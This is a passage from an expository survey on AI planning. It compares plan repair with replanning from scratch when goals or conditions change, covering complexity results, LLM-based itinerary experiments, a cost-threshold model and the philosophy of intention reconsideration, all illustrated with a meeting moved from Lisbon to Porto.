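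These definitions affected the test results. The researchers ran 50 disturbed versions of each of 70 problems from three domains. In the Satellite domain, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%, depending on the problem. Rewrite never ran out of time there, and it proved that the other plans had no repair under its definition. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at a target. The domain's methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so no valid plan calibrates twice in a row. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER calibrated the instrument again.

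In the Openstacks domain, where a factory fills orders, Rewrite and SHOPFIXER repaired everything, while IPyHOPPER ran out of time on some of the harder problems. The researchers had added an action that resets an order so that their disturbances wouldn't make problems unsolvable, and this action also helped Rewrite. In Rovers, where robots explore a planet, SHOPFIXER repaired every version of the largest problem and IPyHOPPER repaired 36% of them. Rewrite was generally the slowest, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from its speed because they couldn't get a working copy and had to write their own version.

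All the disturbances were changes to the world, such as a power loss or a missing sample. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER react only to failed preconditions, so, like PLANEX, they would not detect that the meeting had moved to Porto. Someone could give Rewrite a new top-level task, "arrange a meeting in Porto", but it would then need a method for that task that begins by reserving a room in Lisbon and buying flights there. A normal set of methods wouldn't include one, so Rewrite would report that no repair exists.

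The looser definition seems better suited to a change of goal, because it lets the agent treat completed actions as history and begin the new task from the current state. Someone would still have to write methods for cancelling bookings and include them in the new task, because a method for arranging a meeting in Porto would not normally include cancelling a room in Lisbon.

### Planning that never stops

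The algorithms described so far stop once they produce a repaired plan. A continual planner keeps planning while the agent acts, so it can treat a new goal as another update.

CASPER, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed for spacecraft, keeps a schedule of activities and forecasts of resources such as power and memory. When a new goal or sensor reading arrives, CASPER updates the schedule and looks for conflicts, such as two activities that need the same instrument or a requested observation that has no time slot. It picks a conflict, tries to fix it by moving, adding or deleting an activity, and repeats this until no conflicts remain or it runs out of time. Planning researchers call this method iterative repair. It is a form of local search, which LPG-adapt also uses.

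CASPER ran on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, where goals changed in flight. Other software on the satellite analysed its images for events such as volcanic eruptions. If it found one, it could request another observation, and CASPER would try to fit this into the schedule, displacing a less important observation if necessary. CASPER keeps completed activities fixed and replaces their forecast results with the actual ones. It also stops changing activities that are about to begin, to avoid altering a command while the spacecraft is carrying it out.

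CASPER did accept new goals during execution, but they were of a kind that engineers had prepared for. Each observation has a known duration, known resource needs and a priority, and CASPER can drop one that hasn't started without breaking a commitment to anyone. Iterative repair also isn't guaranteed to find the best schedule, or to find one in time.

Completed work is harder to handle when the agent can't undo it. Goldman and colleagues describe an earlier replanning method by Wang and Chien that relied on restoring facts to their initial state when a plan failed. Goldman's group didn't assume in SHOPFIXER that facts could be restored, because that assumption doesn't hold in many real situations.

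Brenner and Nebel (2009) postpone some of the planning so that a surprise can spoil less of it. Their agents put placeholders, called assertions, where they don't yet know enough to plan in detail. Each assertion specifies what the agent has to find out first. Once the agent has that information, it replaces the assertion with real actions. In the Lisbon case, the plan could contain the placeholder "arrange lunch", which the agent would work out once it knows which room it has and whether the venue allows outside caterers.

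The method mainly addresses missing information and the unpredictable behaviour of other agents, not a principal who changes the goal. It could help with such a change, because an agent that hasn't chosen a caterer has no catering plan to repair. But it has no special procedure for completed actions that the new goal makes useless. Postponing decisions also has a drawback. If the Lisbon agent had waited for certainty before buying flights, it would have had no tickets to cancel, but the fares might have gone up.

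### Keeping valid stretches and bridging the gaps

Recent work in robotics combines several of these ideas. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, study robots that have to touch things to learn about them. For example, a robot has to put every movable object on a mat but can't tell by looking whether a mug is stuck to the table. It plans as though every object will move, and includes a gentle push to test each one.

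After each action, the system observes the world and checks the rest of the plan. It deletes actions that are no longer possible but doesn't fill the gaps immediately, because later checks may change the plan again. When the robot reaches an action it can't yet execute, the system looks for a short sequence of new actions that would make it possible. If it can't find one, it tries to reach the next remaining action, and so on through the plan. It replans from scratch only if every attempt fails. PLANEX similarly planned its way back to the old plan, but Yuan and Holladay's system also has to work out details such as grips and collision-free movements.

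They compared this with replanning from scratch after every mismatch, in 160 simulated trials per method. Their system succeeded in 152 trials and replanning in 145. Where both methods succeeded, their system was faster on average in seven of the eight settings. In the hardest container-sorting tasks, it took 128 seconds on average, compared with 367 for replanning. It fell back on a completely new plan only 14 times in its 152 successful trials.

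The system can also change the goal. If a push shows that the mug is stuck, the system removes it from the list of objects to move. The goal is conditional, and the robot tests the condition by experiment. This is much simpler than a goal revision from a principal, because the designers wrote the rules in advance and the only change is to drop an object that fails a test, such as a pen without ink or a locked drawer.

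Even so, keeping every action the robot can still perform may have a drawback. In the easier drawer tasks, where one of two drawers was locked, the robot executed about 15 actions on average with bridging and 11 with replanning, and replanning was faster overall. Yuan and Holladay don't explain the extra actions. One possible reason is that their check deletes actions the robot can't perform, but not actions that have become pointless. If a drawer turns out to be locked, the robot can't put an object inside, but it may still be able to pick the object up. A plan that keeps the pick-up then needs another action to put the object back on the table.

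## Whether repair is cheaper than planning afresh

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt found that repairing a plan took less computing than planning from scratch on nearly all of their test problems. But Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that no repair method can guarantee this in the worst case, even if the goal changes by a single requirement. They also proved that having to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder than planning from scratch.

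### Two questions about the same problem

Nebel and Koehler use the STRIPS formulation and compare two yes-or-no questions:

- PLANSAT asks whether a planning problem has any solution at all.
- MODSAT starts from a plan π that solved an old problem. The new problem has the same actions, but its initial state and goal may differ. Given a number *k* no larger than the length of π, MODSAT asks whether some plan for the new problem keeps at least *k* steps of π.

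Maximizing *k* means keeping as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler took this aim from Kambhampati and Hendler's definition of plan modification.

They consider three meanings of "keep". In the strictest, the agent may delete old steps but can add new ones only before or after those that remain. A looser version also allows new steps between them. The loosest ignores order and counts the old steps that appear anywhere in the new plan. Suppose the agent in the Lisbon case sends the joining instructions first and prints the badges last, reversing their order. It has kept both steps under the loosest meaning, but only one under the other two.

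Nebel and Koehler compare the questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for either kind, and most researchers believe none exists.

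In their general form, PLANSAT and MODSAT are both PSPACE-complete, so by this measure the old plan makes the problem neither easier nor harder. The old plan can't help in every case, because MODSAT with an empty old plan and *k* = 0 is the same question as PLANSAT. A fast method for all MODSAT problems would therefore also be a fast method for planning. This special case has little bearing on an agent whose goal has just changed, because its old plan is far from empty and its new goal usually resembles the old one.

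### Changing one requirement

Nebel and Koehler therefore also studied the case where the initial state stays the same and the old and new goals differ in a single statement. Suppose someone had a repair method that always handled such a change quickly. They could use it to plan from scratch:

1. Start with an empty goal, which the empty plan already achieves.
2. Add one requirement to the goal and repair the plan.
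3. Repeat until the goal is complete.

In the Lisbon case, this would mean making a plan that gives the guests an agenda, extending it to provide a room, then extending it again to provide flights. There is only one repair per requirement, so if every repair were quick, planning would be quick too. So for any class of problems in which planning is hard, no repair method can always be quick unless the hard problems turn out to be easy after all.

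The argument does not depend on how the repair method works. The method may keep every step or discard the whole plan, so the result applies to LPG-adapt, RESA and any LLM agent that solves planning problems of this kind.

The result shows only that some repairs along the way must be hard, not that most are. It also doesn't rule out a repair method that is ten times faster than replanning on every problem, because a constant factor doesn't change how the time grows as problems get larger.

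### How keeping more steps can make a problem harder

For their second result, Nebel and Koehler needed problems that are easy to solve from scratch but hard to solve while keeping as many old steps as possible. They let each action change only one statement and put further limits on its preconditions, which makes planning possible in polynomial time. They then used such actions to encode satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false", the problem is to decide whether each variable can be made true or false so that every clause holds.

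Their construction is easier to follow as a card game. The agent starts with two cards for each of *m* variables, one marked "true" and one marked "false". There are also *m* + 1 lights, all off.

- The old goal is to have no cards left and every light on. The old plan throws away all 2*m* cards and then switches on the lights, which takes 3*m* + 1 steps.
- The new goal is to have every light on, every variable registered and every clause approved. The agent can register a variable with either of its cards, and approve a clause with any card that makes it true. It can do these things only when all the lights are on. It can't recover a card it has thrown away or switch on a light twice.

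This is easy if the agent doesn't have to retain old steps. It switches on the lights and keeps both cards for every variable, so it can approve any clause.

If the agent must keep at least 2*m* + 1 of the old steps in their original order, it can drop only *m* steps. It has to hold back at least one card for each variable to register it, so it holds back exactly one per variable, which means choosing true or false for each. It can approve all the clauses only if that choice satisfies them, so it has to solve the satisfiability problem. The agent can't avoid this by registering the variables before it throws any cards away. All the lights would have to be on by then, so it would have to drop all *m* + 1 of the old steps that switch them on and add new ones at the start, but it can drop only *m*.

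The problem remains NP-complete when the user adds one requirement and keeps the rest of the goal. Nebel and Koehler show this by adding a statement that the agent can make true only after it has registered every variable and approved every clause. The easy plan is then to throw the cards away at the end instead of the beginning. Checking causal links wouldn't remove any of the old steps, since the user still wants the cards gone. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring those steps to stay in their old order.

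This proof doesn't work for the loosest version of "keep", which ignores order, because the easy plan then keeps every old step. Nebel and Koehler say they couldn't find a similar example for that version. This matters for plan distance, which also ignores order. But plan distance penalises added steps as well as dropped ones, so the plan nearest to an empty plan is the shortest plan. In the blocks world, where a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, finding some plan takes polynomial time but finding the shortest is NP-hard. Minimising plan distance can therefore also be harder than planning.

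### Most repair systems don't keep as much as they can

An agent can avoid this extra difficulty by not insisting on reusing as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler point out that most systems already take this approach, including PRIAR, even though its developers described it as modifying plans minimally. PRIAR finds a reusable part of the plan in polynomial time, but Nebel and Koehler prove that finding the largest reusable part is PSPACE-hard, so PRIAR can't be doing that. They conclude that systems like PRIAR treat the old plan as a promising place to start searching.

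Planners that use derivational analogy are even further from maximal reuse. They store the decisions that led to an old plan, such as choosing a flight because the train would take too long, and replay the ones whose reasons still hold. When a reason no longer holds, the planner returns to ordinary search, and it doesn't have to keep any particular step. The card-game result doesn't apply to these planners, but the result about changing one requirement does, because it covers every kind of repair.

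RESA does look for the plan closest to the old one. It still helped most of the planners that Saetti and Scala tested, so the theoretical difficulty evidently didn't outweigh the benefit on those benchmarks.

Nebel and Koehler think maximal reuse can be appropriate when dropping a planned step causes problems of its own, which they say can happen when a user requests changes. If guests have already booked hotels in Lisbon, an agent might reasonably spend more computing time to find a plan that lets them keep their rooms, but it shouldn't expect reuse to make planning faster.

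Repair is also easier if the new plan needs only a few extra steps. If an agent has 100 possible actions and a 20-step plan, there are 2,100 ways to insert one new step (100 actions in 21 possible places), about 2.3 million ways to insert two, and about 1.8 billion ways to insert three. For any fixed number of added steps, the count is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the exponent rises with each added step.

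Parameterized complexity theory has a stricter standard, called fixed-parameter tractability. A problem meets it if the time needed to solve it grows rapidly only with one chosen quantity, such as the number of added steps, and the exponent on the overall problem size stays the same as that quantity grows. Some restricted forms of plan reuse meet this standard, but an agent can't always tell whether it is facing one of them, because it may not know how many steps it has to add until it has found a plan.

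### Why repair is usually faster in experiments

Experiments have mostly favoured repair. Fox and colleagues found that LPG-adapt produced plans closer to the old ones than replanning did, and could produce them more efficiently. Goldman and colleagues later confirmed these findings and extended them to plans interrupted during execution. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in DriverLog-Time, one of Fox and colleagues' test domains, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%.

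Those percentages measure similarity, not speed. Tewari cites Fox and colleagues' observation that repair's speed advantage grows with the size of the problem. That makes sense if repair time depends mainly on the damaged part of the plan and replanning time depends on the whole problem. If a 200-step plan has one broken step, a repairer may need to look at only a few of the others.

*Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) reports a similar pattern for a method that keeps the planner's search as well as its plan. The researchers solved a problem, randomly changed a value in the state of the world, and then found a new best plan both by updating the saved search and continuing it, and by running A\* from scratch with the same heuristic. Continuing the saved search was generally faster. Replanning from scratch took the same time no matter how small the change was, unless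 the change made the problem much easier.

A new goal would disrupt a saved search more than a changed value would. A\* ranks each partial plan by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost of reaching the goal. If a user moves a meeting from Lisbon to Porto, the costs so far remain correct, but the planner has to recalculate the estimate for every partial plan.

These results don't contradict the proofs, because a worst-case proof is about the hardest problem of each size, while an average depends on which problems the experimenters chose. Researchers usually make a test problem by slightly changing a solved one, so the new problem often has a solution similar to the old plan. Serina, who co-developed LPG-adapt, accepts that adapting a plan is no more efficient than regenerating it in the worst case, but notes that it can be much more efficient in practice, especially when the plan needs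 few changes.

Nebel and Koehler give an example from manufacturing, where engineers write instructions for making a new product by modifying those for a similar one. This saves a lot of work because similar products need similar steps. In the card game, however, one extra requirement forces the agent to rearrange the plan. Ordinary requests can have the same effect. If the user planning the Lisbon meeting adds "Nobody should fly", that one requirement may change the travel, the dates and even the choice of city. The number of requirements that change is therefore a poor guide to how much of the plan must change.

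A mathematical result also favours repair. Bylander, whose earlier work Nebel and Koehler build on, proved that modifying a plan for a similar problem is in some sense more efficient on average than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler doubt that the result applies to real problems, because it assumes an enormous number of actions, exponential in the average number of preconditions and effects per action.

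In their own experiments, Nebel and Koehler found that repair was sometimes slower than planning from scratch. They tested a planner called SPA on problems that involved building a stack of eight blocks. When the old and new problems differed only in the number of blocks, repairing the old plan never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks also started out in stacks, repair sometimes took more than five times as long. SPA would have performed better with its specialised guidance for the blocks world, which Nebel and Koehler had switched off.

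Part of the time in these tests went to matching the objects in an old problem to those in a new one, such as deciding which old block corresponds to which new block. SPA's general method for this took exponential time. Matching also explained why another system, MRL, had different results in two domains. Reuse was always slower than planning from scratch in the blocks world, where all the objects are of the same type, but faster in an email domain, where messages and mailboxes are different types and can't be matched to each other. An agent whose goal changes mid-plan mostly avoids this work, because it already has the right plan and is still working with the same objects.

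If an agent can't predict which method will be faster, it can run repair and replanning side by side and stop when either finds an acceptable plan. This takes at most about twice as much computing as the faster method alone, even if the repair turns out to be one of the hard ones.

### Travel plans after a cancellation

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared repair and replanning on a task that is much closer to the Lisbon case. Each test case consists of a traveller's request, an itinerary the traveller has accepted, and one or more flights, hotels or attractions that are no longer available. The system has to return a complete itinerary that satisfies the original request, or correctly report that none exists. They tested three approaches:

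- **Full replanning.** An LLM reads the request once and extracts its requirements. A program called Z3, which solves systems of constraints, then searches for a suitable itinerary without using the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair.** IPyHOPPER reconstructs the task structure behind the old itinerary and replaces the parts that fail. It doesn't use an LLM.
- **Local editing.** An LLM adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary directly. This system is an adaptation of one called iTIMO, and it gets a limited number of rounds to correct its work.

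The main set has 500 cases with a single disruption. In 125 of them, the traveller required a hotel that had become unavailable, so the right response was to report that no itinerary would work. Another 200 cases, all solvable, have two or three simultaneous disruptions. The table shows how often each approach succeeded, and how much of the accepted itinerary it kept when it found a valid new one.

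| Approach | Language model | One disruption: success | Itinerary kept | Several disruptions: success | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% |
| Full replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
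| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |
| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% |

With one disruption, the best version of replanning solved 485 cases and hierarchical repair solved 484. Replanning did better with several disruptions, solving 186 of the 200 cases to repair's 178. The two methods solved the same number of cases when a hotel and either a flight or an attraction were unavailable. Replanning solved 44 cases to repair's 41 when a flight and an attraction were unavailable, and 46 to 41 when all three kinds of resource were.

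Replanning's lead here is fairly fragile. Hierarchical repair reached its five-minute time limit in 12 cases, more than the eight that separated the two methods, so a longer limit might have closed the gap. Replanning also led only when Gemini extracted the requirements from the request, and it solved fewer cases than hierarchical repair when DeepSeek or Qwen did so. The constraint model was the same each time, so DeepSeek and Qwen probably made more extraction mistakes than Gemini.

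Repair kept far more of the itinerary than replanning did. After one disruption, successful repairs changed about one item on average, while replanning changed between six and seven. The difference was just as large when Yuan and colleagues compared only cases that both Gemini-based replanning and hierarchical repair had solved. But the replanner had no instruction to prefer the old itinerary. RESA shows that an ordinary planner can stay close to an old plan if its cost function favors this, which suggests that replanning could have kept more of the itinerary.

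Local editing used the most tokens, even though it changed so little. With Gemini, it averaged 23,469 tokens per single-disruption case, about 17 times the 1,369 used by replanning. Its median time was also longer, at 13.0 seconds compared with 3.9. Hierarchical repair used no tokens, and its median time was about two seconds both with one disruption and with several. Its average time with several disruptions was 20.2 seconds, but the 12 timeouts account for 18 of those seconds.

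Yuan and colleagues caution against attributing these differences to repair and replanning themselves, because the systems also differed in how many attempts they had, what feedback they received and which replacements they could consider.

### What changes when the request changes

In all of Yuan and colleagues' cases, the request stays fixed and the traveller hasn't begun the trip. Their figures for how much work replanning takes should apply best to a changed goal, because the replanner reads the whole request and solves the whole problem every time. Moving a meeting to Porto should therefore take it about as much work as replacing a cancelled hotel. But it would need a description of the bookings the agent has already made, or it would plan as if the 12 flights to Lisbon didn't exist.

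The success rates for repair are less likely to carry over. All three systems received a list of the resources that had become unavailable, and hierarchical repair looked for replacements only for those. The request "Make it Porto" comes with no such list, so the agent has to work out that the room and the catering must change and the badges can stay. These tests don't measure how well it would do that. Local editing may also work less well when the change is larger. The version that used Gemini solved 46 of 50 cases in which a flight and a hotel were unavailable, but only 19 of 50 when an attraction was unavailable too. The two groups used different itineraries, so the extra disruption may not explain the whole drop.

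The share of the itinerary kept would be a less reliable measure of success if the goal changed. An agent that keeps 93% of the trip has done well if one hotel closes, but has probably missed something if the user has moved the meeting to another city.

Computing costs also matter less in a case like this. Even the 23,469 tokens that local editing used would cost far less than the 60 euros the airline keeps on a single returned ticket. An agent that settles for the first workable plan could easily lose more on cancellation fees than it saves on tokens.

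## Choosing between repair and replanning

An agent that has found several workable plans for Porto should compare how much money and effort each will take from now on and what each will achieve. Money and effort it can't get back are the same under every plan, so they shouldn't affect the choice.

### Counting only future costs

The agent has already paid 1,800 euros for 12 return flights to Lisbon, and the airline will refund all but 60 euros of each 150-euro ticket. Suppose flights to Porto cost the same, and a return train ticket between Lisbon and Porto costs 70 euros:

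| | Rebook the flights | Keep the flights, add trains |
|---|---|---|
| New tickets | 1,800 | 840 |
| Refund on the old tickets | –1,080 | 0 |
| **Still to pay** | **720** | **840** |

Rebooking is 120 euros cheaper. The 1,800 euros in the table is the price of the new flights. The table omits what the agent paid for the old flights because that purchase now affects the choice only through the refund the agent can claim and the seats the guests can use.

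If the fares are non-refundable, rebooking costs the full 1,800 euros and the trains cost 840, so the agent should keep the flights. If there is a cancellation fee instead, rebooking costs just that fee, because the old and new flights have the same price. The agent should then rebook only if the fee is below the 70-euro train fare.

The plans can differ in their results as well as their costs. Suppose the train takes three hours each way. That is another reason to rebook if the fares are refundable. If they are not, taking the trains saves 80 euros per guest but adds six hours of travel, so a company that values its employees' time at more than about 13 euros an hour should buy the new flights.

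The agent weighs the other completed actions in the same way. The agenda folder saves a step in both plans, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Cancelling the room in Lisbon is free either way. Restarting makes sense only if checking the old work would take more effort than redoing it.

This rule favours neither repair nor replanning. If both methods searched every possible plan and compared them by future cost, they would choose equally good plans. In practice, neither searches every plan. Repair tends to find plans close to the old one, while replanning often finds quite different ones. An agent that doesn't have time to try both has to predict which is likely to do better.

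### A threshold for repair

In an unreviewed preprint dated November 2026, Tewari proposes a model for making that prediction. The only checks on the model are Tewari's own numerical tests. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of the firm's investments. The model covers plans that break while the goal stays the same, for example when an airline cancels a flight.

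| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Number of actions in the remaining plan |
| *d* | Depth of the damage: the share of those actions that are broken or depend on a broken one |
| *V* | Value of completing the best plan still available |
| *c*ₚ and *c*ᵣ(*d*) | Cost of computing a new plan, and of computing a repair |
| Δ(*d*) | How much less the repaired plan is worth than the best new plan |
| δₚ and δᵣ(*d*) | Plan distance after replanning, and after repair, divided by *n* |
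| σ | Cost of each unit of plan distance, because other people rely on the old plan |

Replanning is worth *V* – *c*ₚ – σ*n*δₚ to the agent, and repair is worth *V* – Δ(*d*) – *c*ᵣ(*d*) – σ*n*δᵣ(*d*). Repair is therefore the better choice while

*c*ₚ – *c*ᵣ(*d*) – Δ(*d*) + σ*n*[δₚ – δᵣ(*d*)] > 0.

As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort, loses more quality and moves further from the old plan. The left-hand side therefore falls steadily as the depth *d* rises, so there is at most one depth at which the agent should switch from repair to replanning.

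In this invented example, the remaining plan has 12 actions, with *c*ₚ = 20, *c*ᵣ(*d*) = 15*d*, Δ(*d*) = 25*d*, δₚ = 0.8 and δᵣ(*d*) = 0.5*d*. If nobody else relies on the plan, σ is 0 and the left-hand side is 20 – 40*d*, so the agent should repair the plan if the depth is below 0.50 and replan if it is above. If σ is 1, the left-hand side becomes 29.6 – 46*d*, and the threshold rises to about 0.64. Once σ exceeds about 5.6, repair is the better choice at any depth.

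The same method applies to the flights. The train plan is at a distance of 6 from the old plan, and rebooking is at 7. With refundable fares, the agent should therefore choose the trains only if each changed action costs the people involved more than 120 euros.

The agent can also abandon the goal, which in Tewari's model includes handing the problem to a person. It should do this if abandoning the goal is worth more than either repair or replanning.

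Tewari emphasizes the effect of falling planning costs. If *c*ₚ falls to almost 0 in the example while repair costs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 0.21 when σ is 1 and to 0 when σ is 0, so without a penalty for changes the agent would make a new plan after every disturbance. This formalizes Cushing and Kambhampati's argument that the usual reasons for preserving a plan ultimately concern other people.

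This threshold holds only if the replanner is reliable. An extension of the model allows replanning to fail and adds the expected loss of value to its effective cost. Suppose that σ is 0, repair always works, replanning fails 10% of the time, and each failure costs the agent 100 units of value. The effective cost of replanning then rises by 10, and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. In Yuan and colleagues' travel tests, replanning's success rate varied by more than 12 percentage points depending on which language model processed the request, so the expected loss from failures could easily matter more than the price of tokens.

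Tewari tested the formulas numerically on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but the tests didn't involve any real agents. Tewari also compares the model with published experiments, without fitting its parameters to them. One comparison relies on replanning's small, fragile lead over hierarchical repair in Yuan and colleagues' cases with several disruptions.

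### How the plan's structure affects the choice

A single broken action does more damage when many later actions depend on it. Tewari calculates the average number affected, counting the broken action itself, as

1 + *R*/*n*,

where *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain of links. The formula assumes that every action is equally likely to break.

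If 12 actions form a single chain, each depends on all those before it, which gives 66 pairs. If they form three separate chains of four, there are only 18. Using the costs from the example above, this is how the average damage affects the choice:

| | One chain of 12 | Three chains of four |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of actions affected | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Average depth | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Better method if σ = 0 | Replanning | Repair |
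| Better method if σ = 1 | Repair | Repair |

In the single chain, the number of affected actions varies widely around the average, from all 12 if the first action breaks to just one if the last does. With σ at 0, the agent should replan if any of the first six actions breaks and repair if any of the last five does. The two methods tie if the seventh breaks. In the three-chain plan, one broken action can affect at most four actions, which is a depth of 0.33, so the agent should always repair.

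These counts are upper limits on the damage. If the hotel cancels the room in Lisbon and the agent finds another one at the same hotel, the catering and joining instructions can stay as they are, but the formula counts them as damaged because both depended on the cancelled room. An agent that used the formula without looking for substitutes would replan too often.

Tewari suggests favouring plans with separate chains where the goal allows it. In the Lisbon plan, for example, the agent could order catering and print badges independently, so a problem with the caterer wouldn't delay the badges.

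### Where the model fails when the goal changes

Tewari's measure of depth starts from actions that the agent can no longer carry out. The message "Make it Porto" doesn't create any, since the caterer in Lisbon would still accept the order, so the depth is 0. Under the model, repair at that depth takes no effort, changes nothing and leaves a plan as good as any other. An agent that applied the formula literally would therefore still order lunch in Lisbon.

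Someone could adapt the model by defining depth as the share of actions that have lost their purpose. But actions lose their purpose backwards along the causal links, and the requirements are usually at the end of a chain. If the user withdraws the only requirement that the chain of 12 serves, all 12 actions lose their purpose, compared with an average of 6.5 affected when an action breaks. In the three-chain plan, four actions lose their purpose when the user withdraws the requirement at the end of one chain.

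Depth would also become a poor guide to how much work repair takes. An agent may have to replace all of 12 actions that have lost their preconditions, but it can delete 12 pointless actions with almost no effort. Repair can therefore be easy even when a withdrawal affects most of a plan.

The model also has no separate term for completed actions, since *n* counts only the remaining ones. Refunds and cancellation fees could be included in *V* and Δ, which measure what each plan is worth from the present state. But the agent would have to work out what the trains and the new flights cost before it could set those values, and by then it could compare the two plans directly.

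The penalty on distance may also fall, because a principal who asks for a different plan has less reason to want the old one preserved. This could reverse the choice in the example. At the single chain's average depth of 0.54, the agent should repair the plan if σ is 1 and replan if σ is 0. The guests' arrangements still deserve protection, but applying the same penalty to every changed action is a crude way to protect them, because moving their travel dates would cause far more trouble than changing the caterer.

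As a rough guide, an agent can usually repair a plan when a revision, such as adding a dinner or dropping the badges, affects one self-contained part. When a revision such as "Nobody should fly" affects most of the plan, the agent should also make a new plan from the present state and compare its future cost with that of the repaired plan.

### Whether to reopen the plan at all

Comparing plans takes time, and an agent that did it after every small surprise would make little progress. Philosophers have studied the similar question of when people should reconsider something they have decided to do.

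Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), argues that people should normally stick to their intentions without reconsidering them, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A plan to fly home on Sunday lets a traveller arrange a taxi and lets a spouse arrange to meet the plane. Neither could rely on the plan if the traveller kept reconsidering it.

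This default gives way when the person's beliefs or desires change in a relevant way. Bratman distinguishes several cases, using a person who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert:

| What the person learns | Response |
|---|---|
| Going to the theatre is impossible | The person has to reconsider |
| There is another reason to go to the theatre | There is normally no need to reconsider |
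| The tickets cost more than expected, or there is also a string quartet playing | The person may have reason to reconsider |

In the last case, reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change the decision and the improvement would outweigh the time and disruption. The person usually can't work that out without doing most of the thinking that reconsidering involves. Bratman answers that people rely on habits, and that these habits are reasonable if they serve people well enough in the long run. So going to the theatre can be reasonable even if the person would have chosen the quartet after stopping to think.

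The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given what the person knows. He saw no general reason to stick to the intention if the person's view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the disruption caused by changing course, since people fit their other plans around an intention once they have it.

Another objection is that it seems irrational to follow a generally good habit when one can see that it will give a bad result this time. Bratman tries to avoid this objection by limiting his account to cases in which the person doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider. He suggests that designers of AI planners may not need this limit, because they are choosing a general design for an agent with limited computing power.

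Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, had already outlined such a design. Their agent filters out new options that conflict with its current plan, unless an option triggers an override. They call the agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider and bold when it carries on. Their example is Rosie, a robot that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube:

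| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned off the contrast | Reconsiders, then turns it up instead | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, then repairs it | No, because deciding took longer than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No |
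| There is a different spare tube, which is worse | Uses the tube she brought | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Uses the tube she brought | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would delay important work | Uses the tube she brought | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues argue that no override can get every case right. If the agent reconsidered only when a new option was worth switching to, it could switch and skip the deliberation. With a more sensitive override, the agent catches more good options but wastes more time deliberating.

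Unlike Rosie's discoveries, a goal revision changes what counts as success. Rosie can ignore a slightly better tube because her task is still to fix the display. If her employer told her to leave the display and fix a printer, continuing with the display would be disobedient, however much time it saved. An instruction from the principal should therefore always trigger the override.

Stability is still useful for parts of the plan the instruction doesn't affect. An agent that receives "Make it Porto" should reconsider where the guests will meet and how they will get there. It has no reason to revisit the dates, which the user confirmed, or the design of the badges.

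### Experiments with bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents with different degrees of commitment to their plans in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes. Holes appear and disappear while the agent works, so a plan to fill one may become pointless or a better target may turn up. Bold agents finished each plan before considering another, cautious agents reconsidered at every clock tick, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

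Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* summarises results showing that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time reconsidering. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could score extra by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one interrupted its work to consider every change it noticed.

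The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its advantage was largest at intermediate rates and wasn't statistically significant at the slowest or fastest. Pollack explains that both agents have time to think in a slow world, while a fast one offers more options to waste time on but also increases the loss from each missed opportunity. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

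Pollack confirmed that commitment can help, but didn't find the advantage that Cariani describes for caution in fast-changing worlds. This may be because Pollack's filter could let an important new option through, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered on a schedule. Cariani criticises such schedules because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. He proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect the agent can check with almost no effort, such as its price.

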